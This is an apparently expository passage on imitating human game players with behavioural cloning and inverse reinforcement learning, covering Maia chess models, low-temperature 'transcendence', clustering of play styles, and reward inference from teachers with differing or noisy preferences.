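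Maia-3 (Monroe and colleagues, May 2026) is the most accurate predictor of human moves to date, according to *Matilda* (2026), which builds on it. On a common test of 884,049 positions from fast games, Maia-3 matched the human move 57.1% of the time. The best version of Allie, an earlier model that takes the whole sequence of moves as input, matched 55.9%, Maia-2 matched 52.0% and Maia matched 51.6%. Maia-3's advantage over earlier models grows with the players' rating.

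Researchers have also used these models to test how much a game's history helps when the rating is already known. Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 only the current position because they judged the effects of history to be small. Monroe and colleagues found a substantial gain from adding the seven previous positions, but no significant further gain from going back 31. Otter's developers report 55.2% for the full model and 47.6% for a version that receives only the position. That version did much worse than Maia-2, which also does without history, so the gap may reflect Otter's design as much as the value of history.

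Extending the history beyond seven positions did not improve the model further. This suggests that the model benefits more from information about the plan in progress than from information about the player's personal habits, since a longer record should keep revealing those habits. Monroe and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### From skill groups to individuals

Two players rated 1500 can have very different styles, and a rating label does not distinguish them. A developer can imitate one of them by continuing to train a model of the whole group on that player's games. *Matilda* reports that earlier researchers gained four to five percentage points this way, but needed at least 5,000 games per player. With about 1,000 games, the general Maia model was often better than the personal one.

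*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) gets around this shortage by first training a model on prototype players with many recorded games. Each prototype needs around 2,500 games, according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026). The model represents each player by a list of numbers, and a second network finds a starting list for a new player by comparing them with the prototypes. About 20 games are then enough to predict the new player individually. With so few games, continuing to train the general model had improved accuracy by only half a percentage point. However, the model first treats a new player as a blend of the prototypes, and 20 games may not show a habit that none of the prototypes share.

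*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* also criticises move accuracy as a measure, because it misses the natural variability of human decisions. In the three-action game, a clone conditioned on the player being a trader is a perfect copy if it gives trading 50%, hunting 10% and gambling 40%. A clone that always trades copies traders badly, but both clones score 50% on move accuracy because trading is the most probable action for each.

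In other games, developers have given the model a player identity token, an arbitrary code for each person, along with the state of the game. Cilan and Özgövde (2026), in *UBCL*, describe a model by Farhang and colleagues that used such tokens in a third-person shooter to reproduce different players' aiming and movement. Changing the token makes the same network produce another person's style. But a token works only after the model has trained on that player's recordings, so imitating a new player requires either new training or a method like the prototypes.

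### Styles without labels

If nobody noted who was playing, software can group the recordings by similarity. In *Creating Diverse Play-Style-Centric Agents through Behavioural Cloning*, Ingram, van Alten and colleagues (2023) start with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each recording into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the recording from that list. They group recordings with similar lists into clusters and treat each cluster as a style. They then rank the recordings in each cluster by performance, keep the top share and train a separate clone on it, which produces a clone for each style and level of skill.

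Tests of the method used two artificial datasets and recordings of people playing Super Mario Bros. Only one test, on a ten-by-ten grid, had known styles to check the results against, because the styles were created by giving computer players different reward functions. The human recordings had no known styles for comparison. The method finds groups that play differently, but a researcher has to decide how many groups to use and what they mean. Clustering players by inferred reward is a separate method that needs further assumptions.

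A model can also receive a goal. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* describes a standard form of cloning in which the training program picks a later situation from the same recording and gives it to the model as the goal. The clone in the opening example would take the trader's route all the way if it were given "market" as its goal at the village. But the goal is only where the recording happened to lead. If a trader got lost and ended up in the forest, the training data would list the forest as that trader's goal.

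Some developers change the output instead. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into an action. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions, so the policy can steer left of the island in some games and right in others without averaging the two. Cilan and Özgövde mention a clone by Chapa Mata and colleagues that combines a diffusion model with a transformer to copy known players of an action-adventure game. The model by Yue and colleagues gets a similar benefit by producing the parts of an action one after another, so it can represent any mixture of key presses and mouse movements.

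A policy whose action distribution has several peaks keeps the different choices players make, but doesn't show which player makes which choice. It still needs a player label or a history of earlier play to follow one player's plan consistently.

### The Bleeding Edge comparison

Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, looked at what happens to variety in a clone without player labels. They trained the clone on 7,907 hours of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, the team combat game in the launch-pad experiment. It predicted the state of the game controller from a sequence of 128 images.

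Button presses are hard to interpret as a style, so the researchers looked for moments when a player could reasonably do either of two things. For example, when an enemy with over half its health is nearby, the player can attack or run away. The researchers measured how often and how soon each player chose each option, and turned the results into 36 numbers per player. Mapping software then placed similar players close together.

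Among 123 people who had each played at least three games as the character Daemon, fighting and fleeing influenced where each player fell on the map. Everybody fled more than they fought, but some were much readier to fight than others. Players' scores did not explain the pattern. Almost all of the 116 "AI players" using the same character fled. People also differed clearly in how much they explored, while the AI players did not fall into recognisable groups. People spent about 44% of their time as Daemon playing alone. In a smaller comparison across three characters, the AI players spent about 70% of their time alone.

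The 116 AI players were one clone, run from different starting points for a minute at a time. The mixture formula predicts that such a clone will behave uniformly, because every run uses the same blended policy. If the model used every recorded frame, 128 images cover only about two seconds, which is too short to show whether someone is a fighter. Sharma and colleagues did not test a clone with player labels, so the uniformity is better evidence about this way of building AI players than for their conclusion that the AI players are not aligned with humans.

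Pooling does not explain why the clone spends more time alone than human players do, though. A perfect pooled clone would be bland but would still match the human average, so the shift towards solitary play must come from an imperfect fit or from the one-minute test. Sharma and colleagues stopped training before completing one pass through the data, which probably made the fit worse.

Their results for people also suggest that a player's style can depend on the character they play. Of the 23 players who had played at least three games with each of two characters, 11 switched between mainly fighting and mainly fleeing when they changed character. A clone that learned from games with one character that a player was a fighter would have been wrong about many of these players with the other. A per-player clone has to learn how a person behaves with each character, which takes more data than learning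 a single label.

### Behaviour without reasons

General game-playing clones mostly do not distinguish between the players they imitate. Yue and colleagues trained theirs on public videos and play by paid annotators, and describe no labels for who was playing. An annotator assigned a game may have quite different aims from someone who chose to play it and posted the video. Yue and colleagues hope to support instructions such as "play defensively". These would separate kinds of play according to a written description, but two people can play defensively for different reasons.

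Cilan and Özgövde's own system shows that a computer player can resemble a person in style but not in motive. It uses no human recordings. Before each game, the training program sets targets for six measures, including aggressiveness and cooperation, and rewards the computer player for moving closer to them. A developer can approximately imitate a person's style by setting the targets to match that person's statistics. The computer player attacks because attacking brings its aggressiveness score closer to the target, which is presumably not why the person attacked.

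If a developer separates the players of the three-action game perfectly, the per-player clone reproduces each group's policy exactly. But a different group of traders, who chose to gamble in 40% of rounds because they enjoyed it, would have produced the same recordings and therefore the same clone.

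## When choosing the most common action removes errors

A clone that plays each move as often as the players do also repeats their blunders. In the chess position with the early queen attack, it pushes the pawn to g6 and loses a rook in 4% of games, the same rate as the players. A developer can prevent this without retraining the clone by having it always play its most probable move. It will then answer the queen with the knight move to c6 every time and keep the rook.

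### From sampling to voting

Developers control this with a setting called the temperature, τ, which turns the policy π into

π_τ(a | s) = π(a | s)^(1/τ) / Σ_b π(b | s)^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the Lichess shares, this raises the knight move from 49% to about 81% and lowers the pawn push from 4% to about 0.5%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely action's probability approaches 1. Researchers use the term "greedy" for a clone that always takes this action.

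Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the people in the training data. It is actually a plurality vote, since an action only needs a larger share than any other, and the knight move is chosen with 49%. Each recorded action, rather than each person, also counts as one vote, so a player who varies between two moves splits their votes, and someone who plays twice as often has twice as many.

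Choosing the most common action can remove errors when players make different mistakes, even if each player is wrong more often than not. Suppose two players choose between left, middle and right, and middle is best. One plays left 55% of the time, the other plays right 55% of the time, and both play middle the other 45%. In the pooled data, middle has 45% and left and right have 27.5% each, so a greedy clone trained on it always plays middle. A greedy clone of either player alone would always make that player's usual mistake. If both players played left 55% of the time, the pooled clone would always play left too.

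### When the vote beats the best player

A clone that samples actions in the players' proportions earns their average, so it can't beat the best of them when they all supply the same kind of data. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a clone does beat the best player. Their Proposition 2 states that a clone transcends at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the greedy clone, which always picks the most common action, transcends. It is therefore enough to test whether the most common action earns more on average than the best player does. Propositions 3 and 4 each describe a case in which it does.

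Proposition 3 is about one player who knows the best action but is careless. With probability ρ the player picks evenly among all the available actions, and otherwise picks the best one. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, one of them best, and ρ is 0.9. The player then chooses the best move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/30, or 13%, and each other move with probability 3%, so a greedy clone always plays the best move. It does so for any ρ below 1.

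In Proposition 4, each player plays perfectly in a different part of the game and at random everywhere else. With ten such players and 30 legal moves, one player knows the best move in any given position and the other nine choose at random. The best move is again played 13% of the time (1/10 + 9/10 × 1/30) and each other move 3% of the time, so the greedy clone always plays the best move. It beats every individual as long as the test includes at least two players' areas of strength. If the test included only one, the player who is perfect in that area would match the clone.

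Both propositions assume unlimited data, a model that can represent any policy, and players who contribute equally in every situation. They also assume that mistakes spread evenly over the available actions, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. In a single position, the vote picks the best action if its share is larger than that of any single mistake. If a fifth of the careless player's random moves went to one tempting mistake, that mistake would have a share of 18%. This is more than the best move's share, so the greedy clone would play the mistake every time.

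When there are many options, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes, because the wrong votes can split. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) summarises Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 as requiring each voter to be right at least half the time. That threshold matters a great deal with two options. If 101 people make independent errors, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

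In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped propose the original theory, tested a case like this. They made up facts about fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts. For each fact an expert didn't know, the simulation assigned a random wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong country. The team then trained a small language model on text generated from the experts' beliefs. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%, but with greedy choices it answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 gave a range of wrong ones.

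In some games, unlike in a quiz, good players vary their choices on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, a clone that always plays rock because rock makes up 34% of the recorded moves will soon lose to an attentive opponent. The theory leaves this out because it assumes each action has a fixed value in each situation.

Greedy play can also make a clone without memory mix different players' routes in every game. Suppose 40% of players take a northern road and then cross a river by boat. The other 60% split equally between two southern roads and then cross by bridge. A greedy clone takes the northern road, the most common of the three, and then heads for the bridge, the most common crossing, which is a route no recorded player took.

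In chess, mixing different players' moves may do little harm. Shoresh and Loewenstein teamed the 1900-rated version of Maia with a version of Leela, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, to play against Stockfish. When the two disagreed, the team picked one of their moves at random. Counting a draw as half a win, Maia scored 40% alone, Leela scored 35%, and the random team scored in between. With only two players, a vote can't settle a disagreement. But when a separate model used what it had learned from game results to choose which player to trust in each position, the team scored 54%. Maia and Leela evidently made different mistakes, but exploiting that difference required information about who won.

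### The chess experiment

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on Lichess games played from January to October 2023. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to continue the written record of a game one character at a time, without giving them the board position or the players' ratings. The first model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths. It lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

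At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded the rating limit of its training data. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported in 2020 that only 5% of Lichess players were rated below 1000 and that the average rating was 1525. So the model limited to 1000 learned only from some of the weakest players on the site but played at a roughly average level.

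To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at low temperature. They compared each of its moves with 100 alternatives sampled from the same position at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low-temperature moves raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to about 40%, and by more than five points in some positions. At low temperature, the model chose the move Stockfish ranked best in 29.6% of positions, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

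Even at low temperature, the model chose a move other than Stockfish's top choice about 70% of the time. Favouring the most common move probably helped more by avoiding blunders than by finding excellent moves. Zhang and colleagues expected this because a weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with a blunder at one critical moment. If different players make different mistakes at that moment, the sensible move can still be the most common.

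The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, so removing those mistakes produces play at about 1500, but that a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. To check, they measured how evenly players spread their choices in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Choices were most varied in the games up to 1000 and least varied in the games up to 1500.

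This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. It comes from three datasets and mainly from openings and endgames, because most positions in between occur only once. Better players probably agree more on good moves, whether or not this affects how much a clone can gain. A model of this size that isn't shown the board may also be unable to reach a rating much above 1500 by imitating people. An experiment that varied the diversity of the games while holding the players' skill fixed could help separate these explanations.

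Much of the vote is also hypothetical, because few positions recur. A position that nobody has played before has no recorded moves to count, so the model uses what it learned from similar positions to predict what the players would have done. A low temperature then selects the move with the highest predicted probability.

### Clones against human opponents

Maia is a useful comparison because it normally plays its most probable move. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each version plays above the rating range it learned from. The paper compares the version trained on 1100-rated players to a committee of such players, who tend to average out one another's peculiar mistakes.

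Estimates of this version's strength differ. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives its rating in fast games on Lichess as 1487, and its Lichess profile has shown a rating of 1510 in somewhat slower games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports that Maia performed like a player rated only 1251 in fast games arranged against people rated about 1100. Its advantage is therefore somewhere between 150 and 400 points. The public ratings depend on who chose to play the bot and at what speed, which may explain part of the difference.

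The same experiment included Allie, a model that receives both players' ratings. When Allie sampled moves at temperature 1 and imitated players at its opponent's level, it performed at a rating of 1134 against people rated about 1100. That is close to what the average-reward result predicts for a good copy.

Against players rated about 2500, the copy was much less successful. With a label of about 2500, Allie performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves and at 2260 when it always chose the most likely one. The change added about 124 points but left the clone 240 points below the players it was imitating. A version that also looked ahead, searching longer where it predicted a person would think longer, reached 2528. Strong players calculate variations before they move, and a network that predicts their moves without search may not learn to reproduce all of that calculation, in which case choosing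 its most likely move can't supply what is missing.

### Mistakes that survive the vote

Choosing the most common action does not remove an error when the error is itself the most common action. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time, so in those positions the blunder is also the clone's first choice. They also show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move that Maia predicts people will play until they reach a rating of about 1500. Lowering the temperature by any amount would not stop the lower-rated versions of Maia from playing it.

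Comparing the clones gives some idea of how often groups of players favour different moves. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, the 1100 and 1900 clones chose the same move in 65% of positions. In those positions, weaker and stronger players may differ mainly in how often they stray from the same most common move. In the other 35%, the clones predict different most common moves, so choosing the most common move doesn't make the weaker group's clone play like the stronger group's. The 1100 clone chose the same move as a strong version of Stockfish 42% of the time, and the 1900 clone did so 46% of the time.

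Shoresh and Loewenstein checked Maia for specific biases described in Afek and Neiman's 2012 book about good chess moves that people overlook. They collected 10,000 positions in which Leela and the 1900 version of Maia recommended different moves. They chose Leela for the comparison because it had learned without any human games.

| Bias described in people | Maia's moves compared with Leela's |
|---|---|
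| Favouring aggressive moves | More captures and more checks |
| Following rules taught in chess clubs | More castling, and more moves with knights, bishops and queens |
| Overlooking moves at the sides of the board | Fewer moves at the sides |
| Favouring advances over retreats | No aversion to backward moves |

Most of the biases they looked for therefore appear in the clone, even though it plays only its most probable move. But the comparison shows a difference in style, not how much that difference weakens the clone's play, if at all. Castling more often than Leela could be a good habit or a bad one, depending on the position. The aversion to retreats didn't appear, but that doesn't show that the vote removed it. Players at this level may not have much of that bias, or Leela may avoid retreats too.

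Abreu and colleagues also expect real errors to overlap, since people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. They study another way for a model to beat its teachers, which works if people contribute more data on the things they do well. For two contributors, a and b, they derive a necessary condition:

E[(r_a(s) − r_b(s)) · (P(a | s) − P(b | s))] > 0

Here r_a(s) is how well contributor a does in situation s, P(a | s) is the share of the data on s that comes from a, and E is the average over the test situations. Suppose one player scores 0.8 in openings and 0.2 in endgames, and another does the reverse. If each supplies 90% of the data on the part they play well, a clone sampling at temperature 1 scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 in both parts, while each player averages 0.5. If each instead supplies 90% of the data on the part they play badly, the clone scores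 0.26.

In simulations, Abreu and colleagues reached almost perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each knew just 1% of the facts, provided that the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Game recordings may sometimes have this pattern, as when only skilled players reach the last level. They may also have the opposite pattern, for example when a position arises only after a beginner's mistake. Most of the recorded moves from that position will come from players who make such mistakes, and few will show how better players would escape from it.

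### The vote in the three-action game

The players of the three-action game all make the same mistake, and lowering the temperature makes the pooled clone repeat it more often:

| Temperature | Trade | Hunt | Gamble | Worth per round to a trader | Worth per round to a hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 28% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 88% | 0.095 | 0.025 |
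| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The greedy pooled clone always gambles, which is worth nothing to any player. If each of the 100 players cast one vote for their most frequent activity, trading would get 55 votes, hunting 45 and gambling none. Gambling is still the most common recorded action because it is every player's second most frequent activity, while trading and hunting are each the most frequent for only some players.

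Removing gambling from the game doesn't solve the problem for everyone. If the players keep trading and hunting in the same proportions, the pooled shares become 53.3% trading and 46.7% hunting. A greedy clone then trades in every round, which is worth 1 to a trader and nothing to a hunter. At a temperature of 1, the hunters would have received 0.467 per round on average. Choosing the most common action removes the hunters' preference as if it were an error, which raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy. If the hunters played twice as many rounds as the traders, the clone would always hunt instead, and the traders would get nothing.

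Per-player clones do much better in the original game. A trader trades in 50% of rounds and gambles in 40%, so a greedy clone of a trader always trades. It earns 1 per round on the trader's reward function, twice what the trader earned. A greedy clone of a hunter does equally well on the hunter's reward function. The shared bias disappears even though nobody told the developer that gambling is a mistake.

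A clone that has to infer the player from earlier rounds can miss this benefit. Before the first round, its most probable action is gambling. Since a gamble gives no information about who is playing, the clone will gamble in every later round too. If it takes over from a person who has just traded once, it predicts a 44% chance of trading and a 40% chance of gambling, and it will trade from then on.

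The per-player clones succeed only because the bias isn't too strong. Suppose each player still does the unwanted one of trading and hunting in 10% of rounds, but gambles in a share g of rounds and does the wanted activity in the remaining 0.9 − g. Trading's share of the pooled data is

0.55 × (0.9 − g) + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.54 − 0.55g

This is larger than g only when g is below about 0.35. For a single player, the wanted activity is the most common one when 0.9 − g is larger than g, or when g is below 0.45.

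| How often each player gambles | Greedy pooled clone | Greedy per-player clones |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 35% of rounds | Always trades | Always do what their player wants |
| 35% to 45% | Always gambles | Always do what their player wants |
| More than 45% | Always gambles | Always gamble |

If every player gambled in 50% of rounds and did the activity they wanted in 40%, even a greedy clone of one known player would gamble every time. It would earn nothing by that player's reward function, while the player would earn 0.4 per round despite the bias.

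## Inferring what players value from how they play

In principle, an agent given the reward function inferred by inverse reinforcement learning can pursue the same rewards as the players in situations they never faced. Suppose the designer of the game with the village and the bridge moves the market to the far side of the forest. A clone of a trader has learned which way traders turn after the bridge, and it will keep turning that way. An agent that had learned what traders want could plan the new route itself.

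### Features, weights and feature expectations

The developer first chooses features, which are measurable things a player might care about, such as levels gained or time spent with a team. Each feature gets a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a)

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the values of the d features when the player takes action a in situation s, and w₁ to w_d are the weights. The data determine only the weights, so if the developer leaves out something players care about, no choice of weights can add it.

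The next step is to add up each feature over a whole game, usually with later rounds counting for a little less. Suppose each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and a player of the three-action game trades, gambles and trades again. The total for trading is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, and the total for gambling is 0.9. The averages of such totals over many games are the policy's feature expectations, μ(π). Since the reward is a weighted sum, so is the expected reward of a whole game:

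R_w(π) = w · μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. A perfect pooled clone already matches the players' feature expectations.

This doesn't yet determine which weights are right, because many sets of weights fit the same behaviour. If every weight is zero, for example, all policies are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, by Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, describes two well-known algorithms that deal with this ambiguity in different ways.

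Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning (2004) builds a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. At each step, it finds the reward weights under which the players most clearly outperform every policy in the collection, then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the players a noticeable lead, and returns a random mixture of the collected policies. On the pooled data from the three-action game, the mixture would trade throughout in 32% of games, hunt throughout in 28% and gamble throughout in 40%. The algorithm matches the players' features without settling on one reward function.

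Many patterns of play can have the same feature expectations. The maximum-entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the most spread-out one, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the match with the players' feature expectations. This makes better options exponentially more likely. In a game without chance events, the probability of a whole course of play is proportional to e^(total reward), so each extra point of reward makes it about 2.7 times as likely. Mistakes that lose little reward are then common and those that lose a lot are rare, which is a reasonable first guess about people.

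Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, apply a similar rule to single actions:

π(a | s) ∝ e^(c·Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in state s and playing perfectly from then on. The number c measures how closely the player's choices follow those values. Doubling c and halving every reward gives the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether a player is careful or cares a lot about the rewards. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf themselves call this kind of rule "rather awkward and hard to justify". They instead specify how close to optimal the player is likely to be, then look for reward functions under which the observed play would be that good.

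### Fitting a reward to the three-action game

The three-action game needs just three features, one for each activity. The fitting program can start with all the weights at zero, which predicts that players do each activity a third of the time. Players gambled in 40% of rounds, traded in 32% and hunted in 28%, so the program raises the weight on gambling and lowers the other two. It then recomputes the predictions and repeats the adjustment until the predictions match the data.

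At that point, gambling scores ln(0.40/0.32) = 0.22 above trading, and trading scores ln(0.32/0.28) = 0.13 above hunting. Only these differences matter, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The table sets the lowest score in each fit to zero and also shows a separate fit for each group.

| Reward function | Trade | Hunt | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
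| Fitted to everyone | 0.13 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Fitted to the traders | 1.61 | 0 | 1.39 |
| What the traders want | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted to the hunters | 0 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| What the hunters want | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that samples actions using the fitted exponential probabilities behaves exactly like the pooled clone. If it instead maximises the reward fitted to all players, it gambles in every round, as the greedy pooled clone does.

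Each group's fitted reward is highest for the right activity, so an agent that maximises it behaves correctly in this game. But the traders' fitted reward makes gambling look nearly as good as trading, which matters if the game changes. Suppose the player must choose between staying to gamble and taking a ferry that is equally likely to land at the market or the forest. Under the traders' fitted reward, the ferry is worth half of 1.61, or 0.80, and gambling is worth 1.39, so the agent gambles. Under the traders' actual preferences, the ferry is worth 0.5 and gambling 0, so it should take the ferry. The error is harmless in the recorded game and appears only in a new situation, where an inferred reward was supposed to be more useful than a clone.

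### Teachers who nearly agree

One fitted reward makes more sense for a group whose members want almost the same thing. Noothigattu and colleagues study this case. They give teacher i the weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where w* is an underlying set of weights and ηᵢ is random noise. As motivation, they cite a comparison by the philosopher John Rawls. Fluent speakers share a grammar but make slips when they are tired or distracted, and people may similarly share moral rules that they follow imperfectly. In the mathematics, though, the teachers never slip. Each acts perfectly on slightly distorted values, whereas the players of the three-action game have exact values and act on them badly.

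The benchmark is a mixture that picks one teacher at random for each game and copies that teacher throughout. The first theorem concerns how closely an algorithm can match this mixture by matching features. Suppose every feature lies between −1 and 1, and the underlying weights have length at most 1. A policy that comes within ε/3 of the observed feature totals then earns within ε of the mixture, with probability at least 1 − p, if the recordings are long enough and the number of teachers n satisfies

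n ≥ 72 d ln(2/p) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

where γ is the factor by which each round counts for less than the one before. The proof relies on the reward being a weighted sum: policies with nearly equal feature expectations must earn nearly equal rewards. The rest of the allowed error covers the finite number of teachers and the point at which the recordings stop.

With three features and γ = 0.95, total rewards can reach about 35. A worst-case guarantee of getting within 1 point of the mixture, with 95% confidence, would take about 319,000 teachers, with about 91 rounds from each. But in simulations on two small grid worlds, Noothigattu and colleagues used 50 teachers with 30 steps each, and the learned policy earned almost exactly what the mixture did.

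This theorem holds even if the teachers want completely different things. Their similarity matters for whether the mixture is worth matching, which is the subject of the second theorem. A teacher's policy is the best one for that teacher's own weights. Judged by those weights, it does at least as well as the policy that is best for w*. Any shortfall judged by w* must therefore come from the noise, and can't exceed the length of the noise vector times the distance between the two policies' feature expectations. If each weight has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average length of the noise is at most σ√d. The distance is at most 2√d/(1 − γ). Multiplying the two gives

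expected shortfall ≤ 2dσ/(1 − γ)

Noothigattu and colleagues write this as O(dσ), meaning it grows at most in proportion to the number of features (d) times the size of the noise (σ).

They also construct a case in which the loss is that large. Only one action has any real value, and each of a huge number of others combines a different set of irrelevant features. Every teacher happens to like about half of these features slightly, and for every teacher there is an action that combines exactly the ones that teacher likes. These slight likings add up, so the teacher often passes over the action with real value.

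In one of the simulated worlds, a walker crosses a room to fetch milk and should soothe crying babies on the way without disturbing quiet ones. The mixture's reward fell from 3.93 to 0.39 when σ rose from 0.5 to 1. Adding more teachers doesn't close such a gap. The average of their weights would approach w*, but the learner observes only their actions, and averaging imperfect policies still gives an imperfect policy.

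### Can any algorithm beat the mixture?

The third theorem goes further. It states that, for some games, no algorithm can be sure of beating the mixture even with unlimited teachers. The proof starts with a game that has one situation, three actions and two features:

- Action A scores 0.5 on both features.
- Action B scores 1 on the first feature and −δ/2 on the second.
- Action C scores −δ/2 on the first feature and 1 on the second.

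Here δ is positive. If both underlying weights equal some positive v, then A is worth v and B and C are worth (1 − δ/2)v each, so A is the best action. But teachers whose noise favours the first feature will choose B, those whose noise favours the second will choose C, and only those with fairly balanced weights will choose A. Noothigattu and colleagues show that δ can be set so that exactly a third of teachers choose each action.

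They then add four more features and rotate the scores:

| Action | Features 1 and 2 | Features 3 and 4 | Features 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | −δ/2, 1 | 1, −δ/2 |
| B | 1, −δ/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | −δ/2, 1 |
| C | −δ/2, 1 | 1, −δ/2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A is best if only features 1 and 2 matter, B if only 3 and 4 matter, and C if only 5 and 6 matter. According to the proof, the teachers split into equal thirds in all three cases, so the learner can't distinguish them. The learner must give at least one action a probability of a third or less. If that action is best, the learner earns no more than the mixture.

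This proof makes the doubtful assumption that a feature with an underlying weight of zero has no effect on the teachers. In the model, the noise falls on every weight, so each teacher will care at least a little about all six features. If that noise is Gaussian, it favours none of the actions, because they are rotations of one another, and the underlying weights make the best action the most common choice. The three cases would then produce different data, and a learner with enough teachers could tell them apart. The example does support the narrower claim that unlimited data won't help if the noise is confined to the features that matter and the learner doesn't know which those are.

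Noothigattu and colleagues also show how to do better than the mixture in a game with one situation. They assume Gaussian noise and look for weights that would reproduce how often teachers chose each action. They tested this on a version of the two-feature game in which the best action scores 1 on both features and each of the other two actions scores 2 on one feature and −δ on the other. Both underlying weights were 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With δ at 0.5, only about 22% of teachers choose the best action, and about 39% choose each of the other two.

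In these tests, with 500 simulated teachers per run, the most common action was the wrong one whenever δ was below about 1. The algorithm found the best action in every run once δ reached a value well below that, because it uses an even split between two opposite extremes as evidence that the underlying weights are balanced. Choosing the most common action ignores that evidence. However, the tests deliberately used hard cases, and in randomly generated games of this kind the most common action is very likely to be the best.

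None of this makes a single reward work in the three-action game. Traders and hunters differ by more than slight noise around one person's preferences, and gambling is nobody's best action. An algorithm that assumes each teacher acts perfectly would have to conclude, wrongly, that some teachers value gambling most.

### A reward for each kind of player

If players want different things, the developer can fit several reward functions, but the recordings usually don't show which player has which one. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) addresses this with expectation maximisation. The method starts with a provisional reward function for each cluster of players. It computes how probable each recording would be under each reward function and uses the result to assign the recording to clusters, often splitting it between them. It then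 refits each cluster's reward function, giving more weight to the recordings that probably belong there, and repeats both steps until little changes.

With 1,000 rounds from each player of the three-action game, this procedure should find the two groups and the fitted rewards in the earlier table, which still include the bias towards gambling. The result can also depend on where the procedure starts. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, propose first grouping the recordings by their features so that the procedure starts from sensible clusters.

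Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied their methods to a person's driving preferences in a simple highway simulator. Their clustering needs the number of intentions in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, avoid this by using a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that can add clusters as needed to fit the data.

Clustering still treats everyone in a group as wanting the same thing. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead give each person a separate reward function and assume that these functions all come from one population distribution, which the program also estimates. The reward function inferred for someone with a long record mostly reflects their own play, while the one for someone with three recorded games is closer to what is typical of the population. This is sensible when the population is fairly uniform,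 but less so for an unusual player.

In their simulations, a model that assumed everyone shared one reward function got slowly worse as the number of different reward functions grew, while the population model's advantage increased. The simulated demonstrators chose actions by the exponential rule given earlier, and the population model in this comparison assumed the same rule. The tests show that the method can distinguish different aims when its assumption about how people act on them is correct.

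### Splitting a common goal from personal taste

Two people may share a goal and differ only in how they like to reach it. *REPRESENT*, a method that Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, developed for robots, writes the reward for strategy i as

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢR̃ᵢ

R₀ is the task reward everyone shares, R̃ᵢ is the reward specific to the strategy, and αᵢ is the weight on R̃ᵢ. This formula comes from *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020), which tested it on two simulated tasks and real table tennis.

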